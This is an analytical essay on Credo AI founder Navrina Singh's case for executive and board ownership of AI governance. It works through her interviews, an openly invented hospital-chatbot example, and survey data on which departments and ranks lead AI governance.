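# Navrina Singh on board accountability and executive ownership of AI governance

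## Singh's case for moving AI governance above the technical team

Navrina Singh is an engineer who founded Credo AI in 2020 and is its chief executive. The company sells software and advice for AI governance, the practices by which an organisation decides which AI to use, measures the risks and holds people answerable for the results. Singh grew up in India, took a master's degree in electrical and computer engineering at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and spent more than a decade at the wireless technology company Qualcomm before Microsoft recruited her, according to Kumar's *Navrina Singh wins Wisconsin Alumni Association's 2026 Luminary Award* (2026). The OECD's *Navrina Singh*, a profile page, lists product and business leadership roles at both companies. In August 2026 Kumar still listed her as a member of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises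 the White House. She has also served on the boards of the Mozilla Foundation and Mozilla AI, according to *Navrina Singh*, a speaker profile from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance staff.

Singh's central claim is that responsibility for AI risk cannot rest with technical teams alone. She has made it since 2021 in articles, interviews and blog posts, mostly for business readers. She is much more definite about executives than about boards. To show why that difference matters, this section first describes how companies ordinarily divide work between the two.

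### Board, executives and technical teams

A company's board of directors oversees its management on behalf of its owners. The C-suite, made up of top executives such as the chief executive, chief information officer and general counsel, runs the company. Technical teams build, test and maintain AI systems, or help choose them from a supplier.

If a hospital uses a chatbot to answer patients' questions, engineers can measure how often it gives an abusive answer, or whether it serves some groups of patients worse than others. Executives decide what rate of abusive answers the hospital will tolerate and who may switch the chatbot off. Directors ask whether the executives have set such a limit, and whether anyone would tell the board if the chatbot exceeded it.

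Guidance for directors divides responsibility between the board and management in much the same way. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Strategic Governance of AI* suggests that directors ask whether management has properly defined the company's appetite for AI risk, which leaves that definition to management. Guy Gecht, a company director interviewed in McKinsey's *The board's role in managing emerging AI risks*, says more bluntly, "The board's role is not to manage AI." The World Economic Forum's *Empowering AI Leadership Governance*, a toolkit for directors, describes the board's task as overseeing the leaders who make the major decisions about AI.

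### How the argument runs

Singh says in McKinsey's *Keeping artificial intelligence real*, a podcast interview from about 2024, that AI systems are "sociotechnical". Their results depend on engineering, but they also affect people's lives, because companies and governments use them for anything from hiring to military work. Her main illustration is bias, which she says can enter a system through the training data, when a team packages a model into a product, during testing, and after release if the system keeps learning. She thinks the make-up of the team matters, for example in red teaming, where people give a system prompts designed to expose its faults. A group drawn from one background will tend to try similar prompts and miss the same faults.

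Singh then turns to who can decide what result is acceptable. Her best example comes from *How to make AI more responsible*, a Masters of Scale podcast interview from around the end of 2024. Asked about facial recognition, she said that 21 definitions of fairness were in circulation and none was common to all. An engineer can score a system against each definition, but the scores do not determine which one the company ought to satisfy. That choice is about customers, law and values. Singh wants engineers involved and does not say outright that they cannot decide, but that conclusion follows from her example and seems right.

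Singh argues that an organisation has to make its own governance choices early. In *Member Spotlight* (2026), an interview for the Coalition for Health AI, she said that governance has to begin "during design or procurement", not after deployment. Data retention shows why timing matters. Singh told Masters of Scale that a company may forbid suppliers to keep its data at all, while some generative AI suppliers keep data for 30 or 60 days. If the company has already set its rule, it can reject such a supplier or negotiate. Otherwise, it may discover the mismatch after its staff have uploaded confidential files.

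Finally, Singh said in the same interview that governance "needs to come from the top", and that leaders must agree on what a good result looks like before anyone can enforce it. She was answering a question about what chief executives should do, so "the top" means the company's leadership, not specifically its board. Her reasoning rests partly on how people behave. Everyone raises a hand for innovation, she said, fewer do so for responsible innovation, and "everyone disappears" when someone asks who will be accountable. This is an anecdote from someone who sells governance for a living, but it will probably be familiar to people who have attended meetings about risky projects.

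### Governance, responsible AI and compliance

Singh's argument rests partly on a distinction she draws in the McKinsey interview between responsible AI, which is an outcome each organisation has to define, and AI governance, which is the practice that leads to that outcome. For the hospital, responsible AI might mean a chatbot whose rate of harmful answers stays below a set limit for every group of patients. Governance would mean setting that limit, testing the chatbot against it, naming who is accountable for the result and checking again after each update.

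The distinction allows different companies to accept different risks, and Credo AI builds its product on that idea by letting customers set their own thresholds. But if each organisation defines responsible AI for itself, a careless company can set a lax limit, meet it, and call the result responsible. The people harmed, such as patients or job applicants, may have had no say. Singh partly addresses this problem. She told McKinsey that affected users should be involved, and in the CHAI interview she accepted that in healthcare "no single organization can define 'good' in isolation". Her point about healthcare fits poorly with her more general statements, because hiring and lending also affect people outside the company.

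Singh also distinguishes governance from compliance. She told NTT, the Japanese technology group, that compliance is external and often reactive, with the company responding to rules set by a regulator. Governance is internal and covers the company's own risk tolerance and policies, as well as faults that the law may not mention, such as a model that invents facts. At a Fortune conference in December 2025, she called the idea that governance and regulation are the same a "myth" (Estrada, *AI governance becomes a board mandate as operational reality lags*, 2025). She added that governance also includes showing that a product is reliable and fits the organisation's values.

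A company could leave AI governance to its lawyers if the task were only compliance. Once the task includes product quality, reputation and values, no single department covers all of it, and usually only a senior executive has authority over every department involved. Singh does not spell out this inference, but it is a better argument for executive ownership than the general appeal to "the top".

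Singh also argues that governance makes money. She told McKinsey that companies that treat it as a way to build trust will win customers faster and keep them longer. To Masters of Scale, she compared AI to a Ferrari and governance to the brakes and pit crew that let the car go faster and win. The claim is plausible, particularly when a buyer such as a bank demands evidence of testing before it signs. But Singh supports it with client examples, such as PepsiCo, which she says invests heavily in responsible AI because it cares about its reputation. She doesn't compare companies that govern AI well with similar ones that do not. Her claim is also weakened by her remark to Masters of Scale, while discussing big technology companies, that voluntary commitments "don't work". If governance were as reliably profitable as she suggests, companies would need less outside pressure to keep their promises.

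### From the 2021 article to Davos 2026

Singh had made most of this argument by the spring of 2021. *AI governance's time has come. 6 ways to act now* (Silverman and Singh, 2021) addressed companies that had rushed into AI during the pandemic. Singh wrote it for the World Economic Forum with Karen Silverman, founder of The Cantellus Group, and the European Business Review republished it on 29 April 2021. Silverman and Singh answer six common excuses for delay. They tell companies that think it is too soon that AI will always feel too new, and that waiting will not remove its risks because those come from the way it makes predictions. Some companies call governance someone else's job, but the article argues that it belongs to everyone, from the senior executive who sets the standard to the consumer who demands it.

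They also say that better tools for technical staff are welcome "but not enough", and that companies need people who already know how to examine systems from the side of strategy, policy, compliance, risk and audit. They advise companies to start by finding out where they use AI, and to have a well-resourced team, drawn from several departments, with incentives that match the results the company wants. They write that "C-level leaders should oversee and manage AI governance and implementation". That would make executives responsible for both oversight and management, which guidance for directors keeps separate. The article does not mention boards.

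Nearly five years later, the technology had changed and so had Singh's emphasis. *Five Takeaways from Davos 2026* (Singh, 2026), posted on Credo AI's website on 23 January 2026, reports on that month's World Economic Forum meeting. It begins with AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks and take actions with limited human direction. In 2021 the worry was mostly about systems whose predictions might be biased, opaque or wrong. An agent can place an order or change software, and several agents may each contribute to a result that no person chose. Singh wrote that companies had not developed "accountability, escalation paths, or assurance mechanisms" as fast as agents had gained abilities. In her view, trust breaks down when an organisation cannot explain or control what its agents do, even if nothing has failed technically.

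She proposes "a named human owner per agent", records that let people trace how a decision was made, and circuit breakers that can halt agents when their interactions go wrong. She also wants companies to monitor agents continuously, because approval at launch is weak evidence of what an agent will do months later. These proposals are more specific than anything in the 2021 article. A company can check whether every agent has an owner more easily than whether executives have "set the tone".

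It also moves responsibility down the firm, because a firm with thousands of agents will need many owners, most of them ordinary managers. Singh assigns responsibility at the top in the 2021 article and at the bottom in the Davos post, but she does not describe the middle: whom the owner of an agent reports to, which failures must reach the chief executive, and which ones the directors should hear about. She does tell leaders in the Davos post to bring unauthorised AI use into the open without punishing it, and warns that they "can't govern technologies they can't explain". Neither the post nor the article contains anything about boards.

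### What she has said about boards

Singh's most direct statement on the subject, made at the Fortune conference, was that "AI has become a board-level mandate." She was telling companies that their boards want them to adopt AI. In her next sentence, she warned that a company that did not use AI would be "pretty irrelevant" within 18 to 24 months, which means between June and December 2027. Boards may well want AI adopted, and that may even be a reason for closer oversight, but her statement does not assign them any part in governing it.

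Singh has spoken on board oversight at least once. On 18 September 2025 she appeared in Boston with Pamela Snively, chief data and trust officer of the telecommunications company TELUS, and the lawyer Christopher Rosina, in a one-hour session listed as IAPP's *Racing to Responsible AI* (2025). The listing advertises insight into boards' priorities and what they expect of executives, but it does not include anything the speakers said. Credo AI had already used almost the same wording to describe a panel at one of its own events, *Racing to Responsible AI*. Its website also has a recap of a panel with that title, under a heading about boards that turn from firefighters into builders, but that slogan is poor evidence of Singh's own position.

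The claim that boards should own AI governance is at most an extension of Singh's argument, and the weakest part of it. If she is right that AI systems raise questions engineers cannot settle, and that a company needs lawyers, risk officers and product managers to settle them, then the company needs a group with several kinds of expertise, and probably an executive who can decide when the group disagrees. But this does not mean that the directors must take charge. Closing a factory also calls for legal, financial and human judgement, and managers normally handle it while the board approves the plan and watches the outcome.

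Singh's own views on AI literacy complicate the case for board ownership of AI governance. "You can't govern something you don't use or understand," she said at the Fortune conference. She was describing companies where a small AI team understands the technology and everyone else buys it, but the principle also applies to directors. They often come from finance and business management, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (2026), and a commentary in Fortune (2026) describes uneven levels of AI literacy among them. Christine Heckart, who sits on two company boards, said at a roundtable reported in Corporate Board Member's *Boards Must Build AI Governance Now* that boards lack the right questions and cannot make sense of the answers they get. If Heckart is right, a board that took ownership of AI governance now would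 mostly be approving what executives proposed.

The case for involving the board therefore needs another premise, and one candidate is the scale of the harm. Silverman and Singh come close to it when they write that AI failures lead to brand damage, lost trust and legal liability, which are risks that boards already watch. At the same roundtable, Dominique Shelton Leipzig, who advises boards on AI, described a retailer whose supplier's AI misidentified paying customers as criminals. A government investigation, lawsuits and a bankruptcy filing followed, and by her account neither the technology chiefs nor the supplier figured in them. Her story shows who takes the blame, but not whether better-informed directors would have caught the fault in time.

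A second possible reason to involve the board, and perhaps a stronger one, is that the executives who gain from launching AI quickly also set the limits on it, and the board is the body inside the company with the standing to check them. Singh's remark about everyone disappearing when accountability comes up would fit this argument well, though she does not use it that way. The argument supports having the board check whether limits exist and whether bad news reaches it, but not having directors set the chatbot's error rate themselves.

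### Her commercial interest

Credo AI sells to the executives whom Singh advises. She tells companies to begin with an AI registry, a central list of the AI applications, agents, models and datasets they use, and to find the AI tools that staff have adopted without permission. Credo AI lists an AI registry and "Shadow AI Discovery" among its products. The Davos post closes with an invitation to contact the company. McKinsey, which published one of her fullest interviews, is among the customers she named to NTT, so some of her apparently independent platforms have a business connection to her. She may say so much about executives and so little about directors partly because executives, rather than boards, usually buy governance software, though this is a guess about her motive that nothing she has said confirms.

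Singh's commercial interest does not make her wrong. Someone who believed in 2020 that companies would need AI governance had good reason to start a company that supplied it, and her work gives her a view of large firms that few outsiders have. But she would have the same reason to recommend a registry and senior ownership whether or not they reduced harm, so her recommendation alone is weak evidence that they do. Her view of the market is also selective, because companies that approach Credo AI have already decided that they have a governance problem. Readers can judge her argument from AI's social effects to shared judgement on its reasoning. But she also claims that most leaders do not know where their companies use AI, that governance wins customers, and that it fails without leadership from the top, and these factual claims need evidence from companies that never bought her product.

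## The executives, committees and questions she proposes

Singh gave her fullest account of who should do the work of AI governance in the McKinsey interview, which My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast At the Edge* dates to 11 October 2024. She discussed it again with Masters of Scale, in an episode that Pioneers of AI's *How to make AI more responsible, with Navrina Singh* (2024) lists under 27 November. In both interviews she mixes what she sees companies doing with what she wants them to do, and readers have to separate the two, especially when she talks about chief AI officers.

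### The chief AI officer

A chief AI officer is an executive responsible for AI across an organisation, either in a separate post or in addition to an existing one. When Lareina Yee asked in a McKinsey interview how people could stay at the centre as companies adopt AI, Singh said companies were creating "new positions such as chief AI officer and AI ethicist". She said the people in these positions need expertise in data science and core AI, and a good understanding of current policy developments. She also saw companies appointing AI governance leaders to centrally oversee generative AI spread across the business.

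Singh was describing a trend and did not call the post of chief AI officer necessary. She also did not say whom the officer should report to or whether the officer could block a product. She came a little closer to recommending an executive post when she spoke with Masters of Scale and listed having a chief ethics officer among the things covered by ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. But she was interpreting the standard there, not giving her own advice.

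She was right about the trend. *AI governance moves from ICT teams to the boardroom* (2026), from the British standards organisation BSI, describes rapid growth in adverts for chief AI officers. But popularity is a poor reason to create the post. *Why CEOs and Corporate Boards Can't Afford to Get AI Governance Wrong* (2024), which Bean wrote with three partners at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), repeats a remark one of the four made to the New York Times that companies want to say they have a chief AI officer "because that makes them look good". The four argue that AI governance belongs to the whole C-suite, and they cite a BCG report, "Every C-Suite Member Is Now a Chief AI Officer". They advise companies to ask whether they need a separate post, and accept that some will, perhaps only for a transitional period. They give the example of JPMorgan, which put its chief data and analytics officer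 on the bank's operating committee, reporting directly to the chief executive.

An opinion piece on ITWeb argues for a chief AI officer, but says the chief information officer might be able to own AI instead if the company makes this explicit and widens the job to include AI strategy, model risk, staff adoption and assurance to the board. Chief information officers already look after cyber security, daily service and ageing systems, so AI that falls to them "by assumption, not mandate" will get only the attention left over.

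ITWeb's condition seems more important than the choice of title. Spreading responsibility across the C-suite is a good way to make every executive learn about AI, but it does not help when the head of marketing wants to launch a chatbot and the general counsel objects. If the company has named nobody to decide, the dispute goes to the chief executive or drags on. Singh's description could fit a new post or an enlarged old one, because it covers what the person should know but not what they have the authority to do.

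### Who is at the table, and who answers

Yee also asked who took part when companies chose the values that guide their AI. Singh named chief data and AI officers, governance and risk officers, leaders responsible for consent and personal data, "and, most importantly, impacted users". Here too she was describing what she sees, but "most importantly" shows she approves.

Her list resembles an AI governance committee, a group of managers from several departments that sets AI policy and reviews AI uses, but it is unusual in including affected users. A commentary in Fortune (2026) proposes a senior committee of the chief AI officer, the heads of information security, compliance, privacy and internal audit, and operational leaders who know how AI affects the business. It would report to the board regularly, but it has no seats for customers, patients or job applicants. Singh leaves out security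 and operations, although in 2021 she and Silverman wanted a broad team drawn from different "skillsets, generations and cultures" to choose the policy framework for releasing AI.

Singh does not explain how affected users would take part. A hospital could seat two patients on its committee, but an employer could hardly seat the applicants its software rejects. It would have to recruit similar people as testers or consult the applicants outside the committee, which is easier to arrange than membership but makes their views easier to ignore.

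In *AI Governance Roles*, Kausar (2026), chief AI officer at a firm that advises regulated financial institutions, objects to the way companies use such committees. He writes that when he asks senior leaders who owns a particular AI system, they most often name the AI governance committee, which he considers a failure. In his view, many people can be responsible for parts of the work, but only one can be accountable for the system and answer for it when it goes wrong. A committee can meet every month, study its dashboards and keep minutes without anybody's performance review depending on the result.

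Kausar illustrates this with a pattern from his practice. A bank's credit committee approves a machine learning model for loan decisions after six functions, from data to legal, have each done their part and the validators have tested the model on the population used to train it. Kausar faults the approval framework rather than the model, because nobody had the job of asking whether that population covered the groups of borrowers for whom the committee was approving the model.

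Kausar grants that AI systems need expertise from several departments, and that regulated firms deliberately spread oversight so that nobody holds unchecked power. He could have given this more weight, since a single owner who gains from the launch may be worse than a slow committee. His scheme is also inconsistent. He wants one person to be accountable from approval to retirement, but he assigns accountability to a business sponsor at approval, then to the data governance lead, the model risk lead and the head of independent validation, and finally to the business owner at deployment. That creates four handoffs, and he says himself that governance breaks at handoffs.

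A company seems to need both an owner who answers for the system and a committee that can challenge that owner. The World Economic Forum's *Businesses aren't prioritizing AI governance. Here's why that holds them back* (2026) points to a playbook that pairs named AI stewards with cross-functional councils. Houlihan, in *What AI governance demands of the teams putting it into practice*, wants every AI use tied to a responsible owner, a risk assessment and evidence supporting its approval.

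Singh's position answers part of Kausar's objection. She told McKinsey that companies should ask whether they have "the right people to be accountable", then added, "And who is at the table?" This combines two questions that Kausar wants kept separate, since the right people may all be at the table without any of them being answerable for the system. Her call in January 2026 for a named human owner for every agent is much closer to his demand. She proposed this only for agents, which excludes a model that scores loan applications, though it is hard to see why she would object to extending the rule. Kausar also insists that the owner have enough power to enforce decisions on every department that touches the system. Without that power, an owner is mainly someone to blame. Singh has not said how much power the owner should have.

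### Four questions and a step that never ends

Yee asked Singh what companies should look at beyond existing regulation, and Singh replied with four questions. The first is where and how the organisation uses AI, and the answer is a registry. Singh told Masters of Scale that leaders should worry more about AI applications than about stored data, because unused data carries little risk. That is reasonable for unfair decisions but wrong for theft, since a hacker can steal records that no AI system has used.

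Next, she asks how the organisation measures the risk, and which benchmarks and evaluations match its values. In her example from Masters of Scale, a company that buys hiring software has to decide how it will check that the software does not leave out a demographic group. She asks who is accountable only after these questions. The order is odd, because somebody has to choose the benchmarks before anyone can test against them. Her advice to chief executives works better, since it has leaders agree on the goal before anyone enforces it.

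Her last question is whether the organisation can do all this "in a standardized way" across the business, with suitable tools. She means software for running language models and other machine learning models, connected to software for tracking risk and compliance. Credo AI sells such tools, but the question is fair. A firm with five AI uses can manage with a spreadsheet, but one with five hundred cannot compare results across teams if each team invents its own fairness test.

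Singh also proposes constant measurement, a step she calls "never done", in which the organisation keeps reviewing its answers to the four questions and changes course. She justifies it by saying that "you can't manage things you can't measure". This goes too far, because a hospital has to manage the risk that a patient gets a bad answer from a chatbot and gives up on seeking care, even though that outcome doesn't show up in the chatbot's error rate.

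By April 2026 her advice had become more practical. She told CHAI that organisations should build the registry, triage the uses by risk, and take at least one high-risk use through the whole process. Doing so teaches them what to measure, where to find the evidence, how to validate it and how to produce a risk or compliance report. Silverman and Singh had already recommended in 2021 that companies select discrete uses to avoid being overwhelmed. Starting with one high-risk use is good advice, because a team quickly finds out which evidence it lacks. The triage is the weak point because it comes before testing. The organisation has to rank its uses by guessing what could go wrong, and it may never test a use that it ranks too low.

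### The same questions in the boardroom

Singh put these questions to organisations and has not presented them as a list for directors to use. The middle column below shows one way a director could adapt them. For comparison, the last column draws on *Boardroom Tool* (Clinton and Kenyon, 2025), which offers more than 50 questions on AI and cyber security to members of the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), the American association for board members.

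| Singh's subject | How a director might put it to management | Nearest question from Clinton and Kenyon |
|---|---|---|
| Where the organisation uses AI | How do you know the registry is complete? | How are we using AI? |
| Risk, measured against company values | Which limits have you set, and which systems exceed them? | Can we quantify the risks of the uses we expect? |
| Accountable people | Who answers for each high-risk system? | Who will lead our AI effort, and what qualifies them? |
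| Scaling with tools | Do all departments run the same tests? | Does the budget cover continuous monitoring, testing and auditing? |
| Constant measurement | What has changed since your last report? | Can we keep risk acceptable if the AI "drifts"? |

The NACD list is much broader than Singh's. Clinton and Kenyon include questions about cost and return, competitors, the riskiest suppliers and insurance. They also ask whether the board has enough expertise to oversee AI and whether it needs a new committee. Singh asks nothing about the board's own competence. Clinton and Kenyon are as noncommittal as she is about a chief AI officer, and have directors ask, "Do we need a Chief AI Officer?" A board that asked all 50 NACD questions in one meeting would have time only for short answers, whereas Singh's list is brief and gives a rough order of work.

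### An invented example: the hospital chatbot

Singh told CHAI that a patient-facing chatbot might have to meet fairness and toxicity thresholds, which could differ between organisations. She gave no figures. The hospital, chatbot and numbers in the following example are all invented.

The hospital buys a chatbot that answers patients' questions about appointments, medicines and preparing for procedures. It will give about 40,000 answers a month, four-fifths of them in English and the rest in Spanish. In the registry, staff record the application, the supplier's language model it runs on and the leaflets it draws on. They name the director of patient services as its owner. They rate it high-risk because a wrong answer about a blood thinner can injure someone.

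The hospital's AI governance committee proposes three limits:

- At most 2% of answers may contain a medically significant error.
- At most 1 answer in 10,000 may be abusive.
- The error rate in Spanish may exceed the rate in English by at most one percentage point.

These look strict until someone multiplies them out. At 40,000 answers a month, they permit 800 wrong answers and four abusive ones.

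Before the launch, nurses check 1,600 answers in English and 400 in Spanish. They find 24 errors in English, or 1.5%, and 12 in Spanish, or 3%. The overall error rate is 1.8%, or 36 errors in 2,000 answers. The chatbot meets the general limit but fails the one on fairness, a failure that a hospital would have missed if it had looked only at the average.

The nurses find no abusive answers, but their sample of 2,000 is too small to support the hospital's claim. When a sample of *n* answers contains no cases, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Here that is 3 in 2,000, or 15 times the limit. The hospital would need about 30,000 clean answers to support its claim. Nurses cannot read that many, so the hospital needs software to score them and someone to check the software.

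The supplier corrects the Spanish material and the hospital tests the new version on larger samples. The error rate is now 1.5% in English and 2% in Spanish, or 1.6% overall, and the software detects no abusive answers among 30,000. The hospital launches the chatbot. At the start of the third month the supplier updates its model, and the error rate rises to 2.6%, or about 1,040 wrong answers a month. The hospital notices because it has kept measuring, as Singh advises.

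It is much less clear who may switch the chatbot off. The director of patient services owns it, but would have to find staff to answer the telephones instead. The head of IT knows how to disable it, but has no mandate to do so. The chief medical officer wants it stopped, but the committee does not meet for three weeks, and the chatbot will give more than 700 wrong answers in that time. The hospital could have answered all of Singh's questions and still be in this position. The circuit breakers she has proposed are for interactions between agents, and people still have to decide what trips them. The gap is surprising, because Silverman and Singh observed in 2021 that most companies lack the staying power to withdraw a product voluntarily. The hospital could have closed it by adding a line to the registry before the launch that lets the chief medical officer suspend the chatbot without anyone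 else's approval.

The 2% limit raises a similar difficulty. Credo AI's customers set their own thresholds, but this hospital's chief medical officer would prefer 1% and its director of patient services would be happy with 3%. Singh wants the leadership to agree, and does not say who decides if it cannot. Singh (2023), in *Written Statement of Navrina Singh*, told a US Senate forum that the organisation building an AI system "should be consulted" about acceptable performance metrics. Here, that would give the supplier a say in the limit but not the final decision. She also urged Congress to make companies disclose how they evaluate and govern their AI, which might at least let patients learn that the hospital had chosen 2%.

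Advice for directors, such as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Governance of AI* (2025), mostly leaves executives to set the figure. Kausar would involve directors more, through a board-level AI risk committee that examines the most consequential decisions. In this case, executives might set the 2% and the board might approve a plainer rule, such as requiring the chatbot to make no more errors than the nurses' telephone line it replaces. That rule would require someone to measure the telephone line's errors too.

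Finally, the executives report to the board. EqualAI (2026), a non-profit that publishes a playbook for boards, says only 6% of boards have set AI metrics for management reporting, so the hospital's managers would probably have to choose what to include. They could give the three limits, the results in each language, the date on which errors passed 2%, the number of days the chatbot kept running after that, and the name of the person who let it run. If they instead reported only the quarterly average, the board would not see that errors had passed the limit, because two months at 1.6% and one at 2.6% average 1.93%.

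## What surveys show about who owns AI governance

Surveys can show how companies that never bought Credo AI's software divide the work of AI governance, but Singh's company co-produced the report based on the most detailed one, IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025). IAPP ran the survey in spring 2024 with more than 670 respondents in 45 countries and territories, and 25 of the questions were about AI governance. IAPP added case studies of seven companies, including Mastercard and IBM.

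In a short statement in the report, Singh says there is "no clear best practice" for structuring AI governance teams. Some companies put the work in compliance or ethics, others create a separate function, and many split it between privacy, legal, security and risk teams. She thinks this is why organisations assess AI risks inconsistently. The statement is compatible with her view that governance has to come from the top, since a company can put the team in any department and still hold its chief executive accountable for the results. But she is more cautious here than in her interviews, and the survey results support that caution.

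### Which department leads

Privacy teams and legal and compliance teams each led AI governance at 22% of the organisations. IT led at 17%, data governance at 10%, ethics and compliance at 6% and security at 5%.

IAPP asked respondents whether they were confident that their organisation could comply with the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Overall, 52% were somewhat or totally confident. The share was 36% where IT led AI governance, 67% where privacy led and 74% where ethics and compliance led. IAPP concludes that privacy and ethics teams are better candidates for the job than IT.

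Some of these groups are small. IAPP reports that security led at 24 organisations, or 5%, so about 480 people must have answered the question about departments. That would put ethics and compliance in charge at about 30 organisations and IT at about 80, with margins of error of roughly 16 and 11 percentage points. The 38-point gap between them is too large for chance to explain, but chance could easily explain the seven-point gap between ethics and privacy.

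A bigger problem is that the organisations where IT leads use AI less. IT led at 28% of the organisations that did not use AI, but at only 10% of those that used it for automated decisions. Among respondents whose organisations did not use AI, only 19% were confident about the Act, and 46% said it did not apply to them. Part of IT's low score therefore comes from organisations that had little to comply with. Ethics and compliance teams led at larger companies, which averaged 43,460 employees against 24,565 across the sample and can probably also afford lawyers who have studied the Act.

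The respondents' own jobs matter too. In AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance*, Ashley Casovan, who runs IAPP's AI Governance Center, says that surveying privacy professionals "introduces a little bias". For this question the bias could be large. A privacy officer whose own department leads is grading herself, while one at a company where IT leads is grading her colleagues. These are people who tend to think well of their own work: in IAPP's *Privacy Governance Report 2024* (2024), nine in ten respondents were at least somewhat confident in their organisation's privacy programme. (The AdExchanger article also reports that 67% of companies give privacy the main responsibility for AI governance. It has probably confused that share, which is 22% in IAPP's report, with the 67% who were confident where privacy led.)

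Confidence also doesn't measure compliance. Respondents were predicting how their organisations would cope with the Act before it came into force in August 2024, and nobody checked their predictions. A lawyer who knows the Act well may be less confident than a manager who has only read a summary.

Even so, two other results count against IT. IT led AI governance at 17% of organisations overall, but at 21% of those whose respondents complained that AI governance had no clear mandate and 22% of those where expectations for AI were unclear. These complaints do not depend on anyone's view of the Act, and they fit Singh's argument that engineers cannot settle questions of law and values by themselves. Together with the confidence figures, they are a modest reason to have a team outside IT lead AI governance. They do not show how senior the leader should be, because a privacy team can report to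 the chief executive or sit four levels down.

### How senior the leader is

IAPP asked about seniority separately, and the results seem to weaken Singh's case. When the most senior AI governance employee was in the C-suite, 52% of respondents were confident about the Act, the same as the overall figure, compared with 71% when that person was a senior vice president. IAPP says C-suite leadership generally goes with less mature programmes and seems to be the default for organisations that are just starting.

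Much of this gap disappears in the last column of the table, which leaves out respondents who said the Act did not apply to their organisation. Those respondents had no reason to call themselves confident, and they made up 28% of the C-suite group, compared with 12% of the senior vice president group.

| Most senior AI governance employee | Confident | Act does not apply | Confident, where the Act may apply |
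|---|---|---|---|
| C-suite member | 52% | 28% | 71% |
| Executive vice president | 69% | 21% | 87% |
| Senior vice president | 71% | 12% | 82% |
| Vice president | 51% | 27% | 70% |
| Director (a manager, not a board member) | 53% | 21% | 67% |
| Senior manager | 61% | 17% | 73% |
| Manager | 58% | 27% | 79% |

After this correction, the difference between the C-suite and senior vice presidents shrinks from 19 points to 11. The C-suite group then probably contains about 40 people and the senior vice president group about 80, so chance could produce a gap that size. The figures in the table also don't rise or fall steadily with rank, and ordinary managers do better than the C-suite.

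Company size accounts for some of what remains. Of the organisations with a C-suite leader, 59% had annual revenue below $1 billion, compared with 32% of those led by a senior vice president. In a small firm, the chief executive may run AI governance because there is nobody else to do it. IAPP's claim about maturity also fits poorly with its figures on AI governance committees. It treats these committees as a sign of maturity in larger companies, but 53% of organisations with a C-suite leader had one, close to the 59% for those led by a senior vice president.

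The question is also a poor test of Singh's position, because she wants executives to set the direction and answer for the result, which they can do without being the most senior specialist. If a senior vice president runs the programme and the general counsel is accountable for it, IAPP counts the company under "senior vice president", though Singh would presumably be satisfied. Such arrangements are common. The most senior AI governance employee ultimately reported to the general counsel or head of legal at 23% of organisations, to the chief executive at 17% and to the chief information officer at 14%. IAPP's top rank, "Board member: C-suite", also combines board members with executives, and any argument about board ownership has to separate the two.

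Answers about obstacles to AI governance are better evidence for Singh's view. Lack of representation at senior levels was cited by 35% of respondents, and lack of board support by only 10%. If they are right, AI governance staff lack senior representation more often than they lack support from directors. Respondents may underestimate the lack of board support, because many of them rarely meet a director and may take silence for support. They may also overstate the lack of senior representation, since people in most professions would like more of their colleagues in senior posts. Neither figure shows that promoting someone would improve the results.

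These findings run against Credo AI's commercial interest, because the company promotes senior ownership but reports that C-suite programmes look immature. That interest is easier to see in the report's claim that AI governance "has proved its value to organizations", which a survey of opinions cannot establish.

IAPP has surveyed its members again since then. *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025* (Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde, 2025) describes a survey of 74 questions that more than 600 people answered between April and June 2025. The survey covers digital governance as a whole, including privacy and cyber security. Only IAPP members can see the full results, and the public summary does not update the comparisons between IT and privacy or between ranks.

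### What boards report

Surveys of directors instead cover whether boards pay attention to AI at all. For *Governance of AI* (2025), the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte surveyed 695 people in 56 countries in January and February 2025, 84% of them board members and the rest executives. AI was not on the board's agenda for 31% of respondents, down from 45% in mid-2024. Another 19% said their boards discussed it once a year, 33% twice a year and 17% at every meeting. Two-thirds said their boards had little or no knowledge or experience of AI.

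Deloitte also asked which executives boards mainly talked to about AI. The chief information and technology officers came first, at 72%, followed by the chief executive at 52% and the chief financial officer at 27%. Only 12% named the chief risk officer. The list had no entry for the general counsel or the head of privacy, and just 6% chose "other". In IAPP's sample, privacy and legal teams together led AI governance at 44% of organisations. The samples differ, and boards may naturally talk to technology chiefs about what AI to buy. But if both results are roughly right, many boards hear about AI mainly from the people who build or buy it and seldom from those who are supposed to check it, which matters more for oversight than how often AI is on the agenda.

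### Where the 36% and the 6% come from

In NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025), 146 respondents selected the AI oversight activities that their boards had performed. Fifty-three (36%) selected adopting an AI governance framework, and nine (6%) selected setting metrics for management's reports on AI. Both percentages appear often in advice to directors, and EqualAI's *AI Governance Playbook for Boards* prints them without naming a source beside them.

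NACD put the same question to private companies and got 65 responses, which it reports in its *2025 Private Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025). *Implementing AI Governance*, a guide for NACD members by Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen (2025), gives a total of 211 responses and labels them all as coming from the public company survey. But 211 is the sum of the 146 public and 65 private responses, and the guide's percentages fit only if the two groups are combined. For example, the guide gives 21% as the share of boards that had audited where the company uses AI, which matches 33 public and 11 private boards, or 44 out of 211.

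| What the board has done | Public companies (146) | Private companies (65) | Both (211) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set aside time for the full board to discuss AI | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Adopted an AI governance framework | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| Written AI oversight into committee charters | 27% | 18% | 25% |
| Audited where the company uses AI | 23% | 17% | 21% |
| Set metrics for management's reports | 6% | 15% | 9% |

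The 36% and 6% figures are for public companies, so quoting them with a sample of 211 mixes two sets of results. For all 211 responses, the figures are 33% and 9%. Private boards were more likely to have set metrics, but only ten boards in one group and nine in the other had done so, so it would be unwise to look for a reason.

The figures are also limited because NACD asked what the board had done. A company whose executives wrote an AI governance framework without a board vote could count among the 64% without a framework. Likewise, boards outside the 6% may still receive good metrics that management chose. Other evidence does suggest that useful metrics are scarce. In IAPP's survey, 61% of respondents said that a lack of tangible metrics made it hard to report on AI governance, while 23% cited directors' poor understanding of AI.

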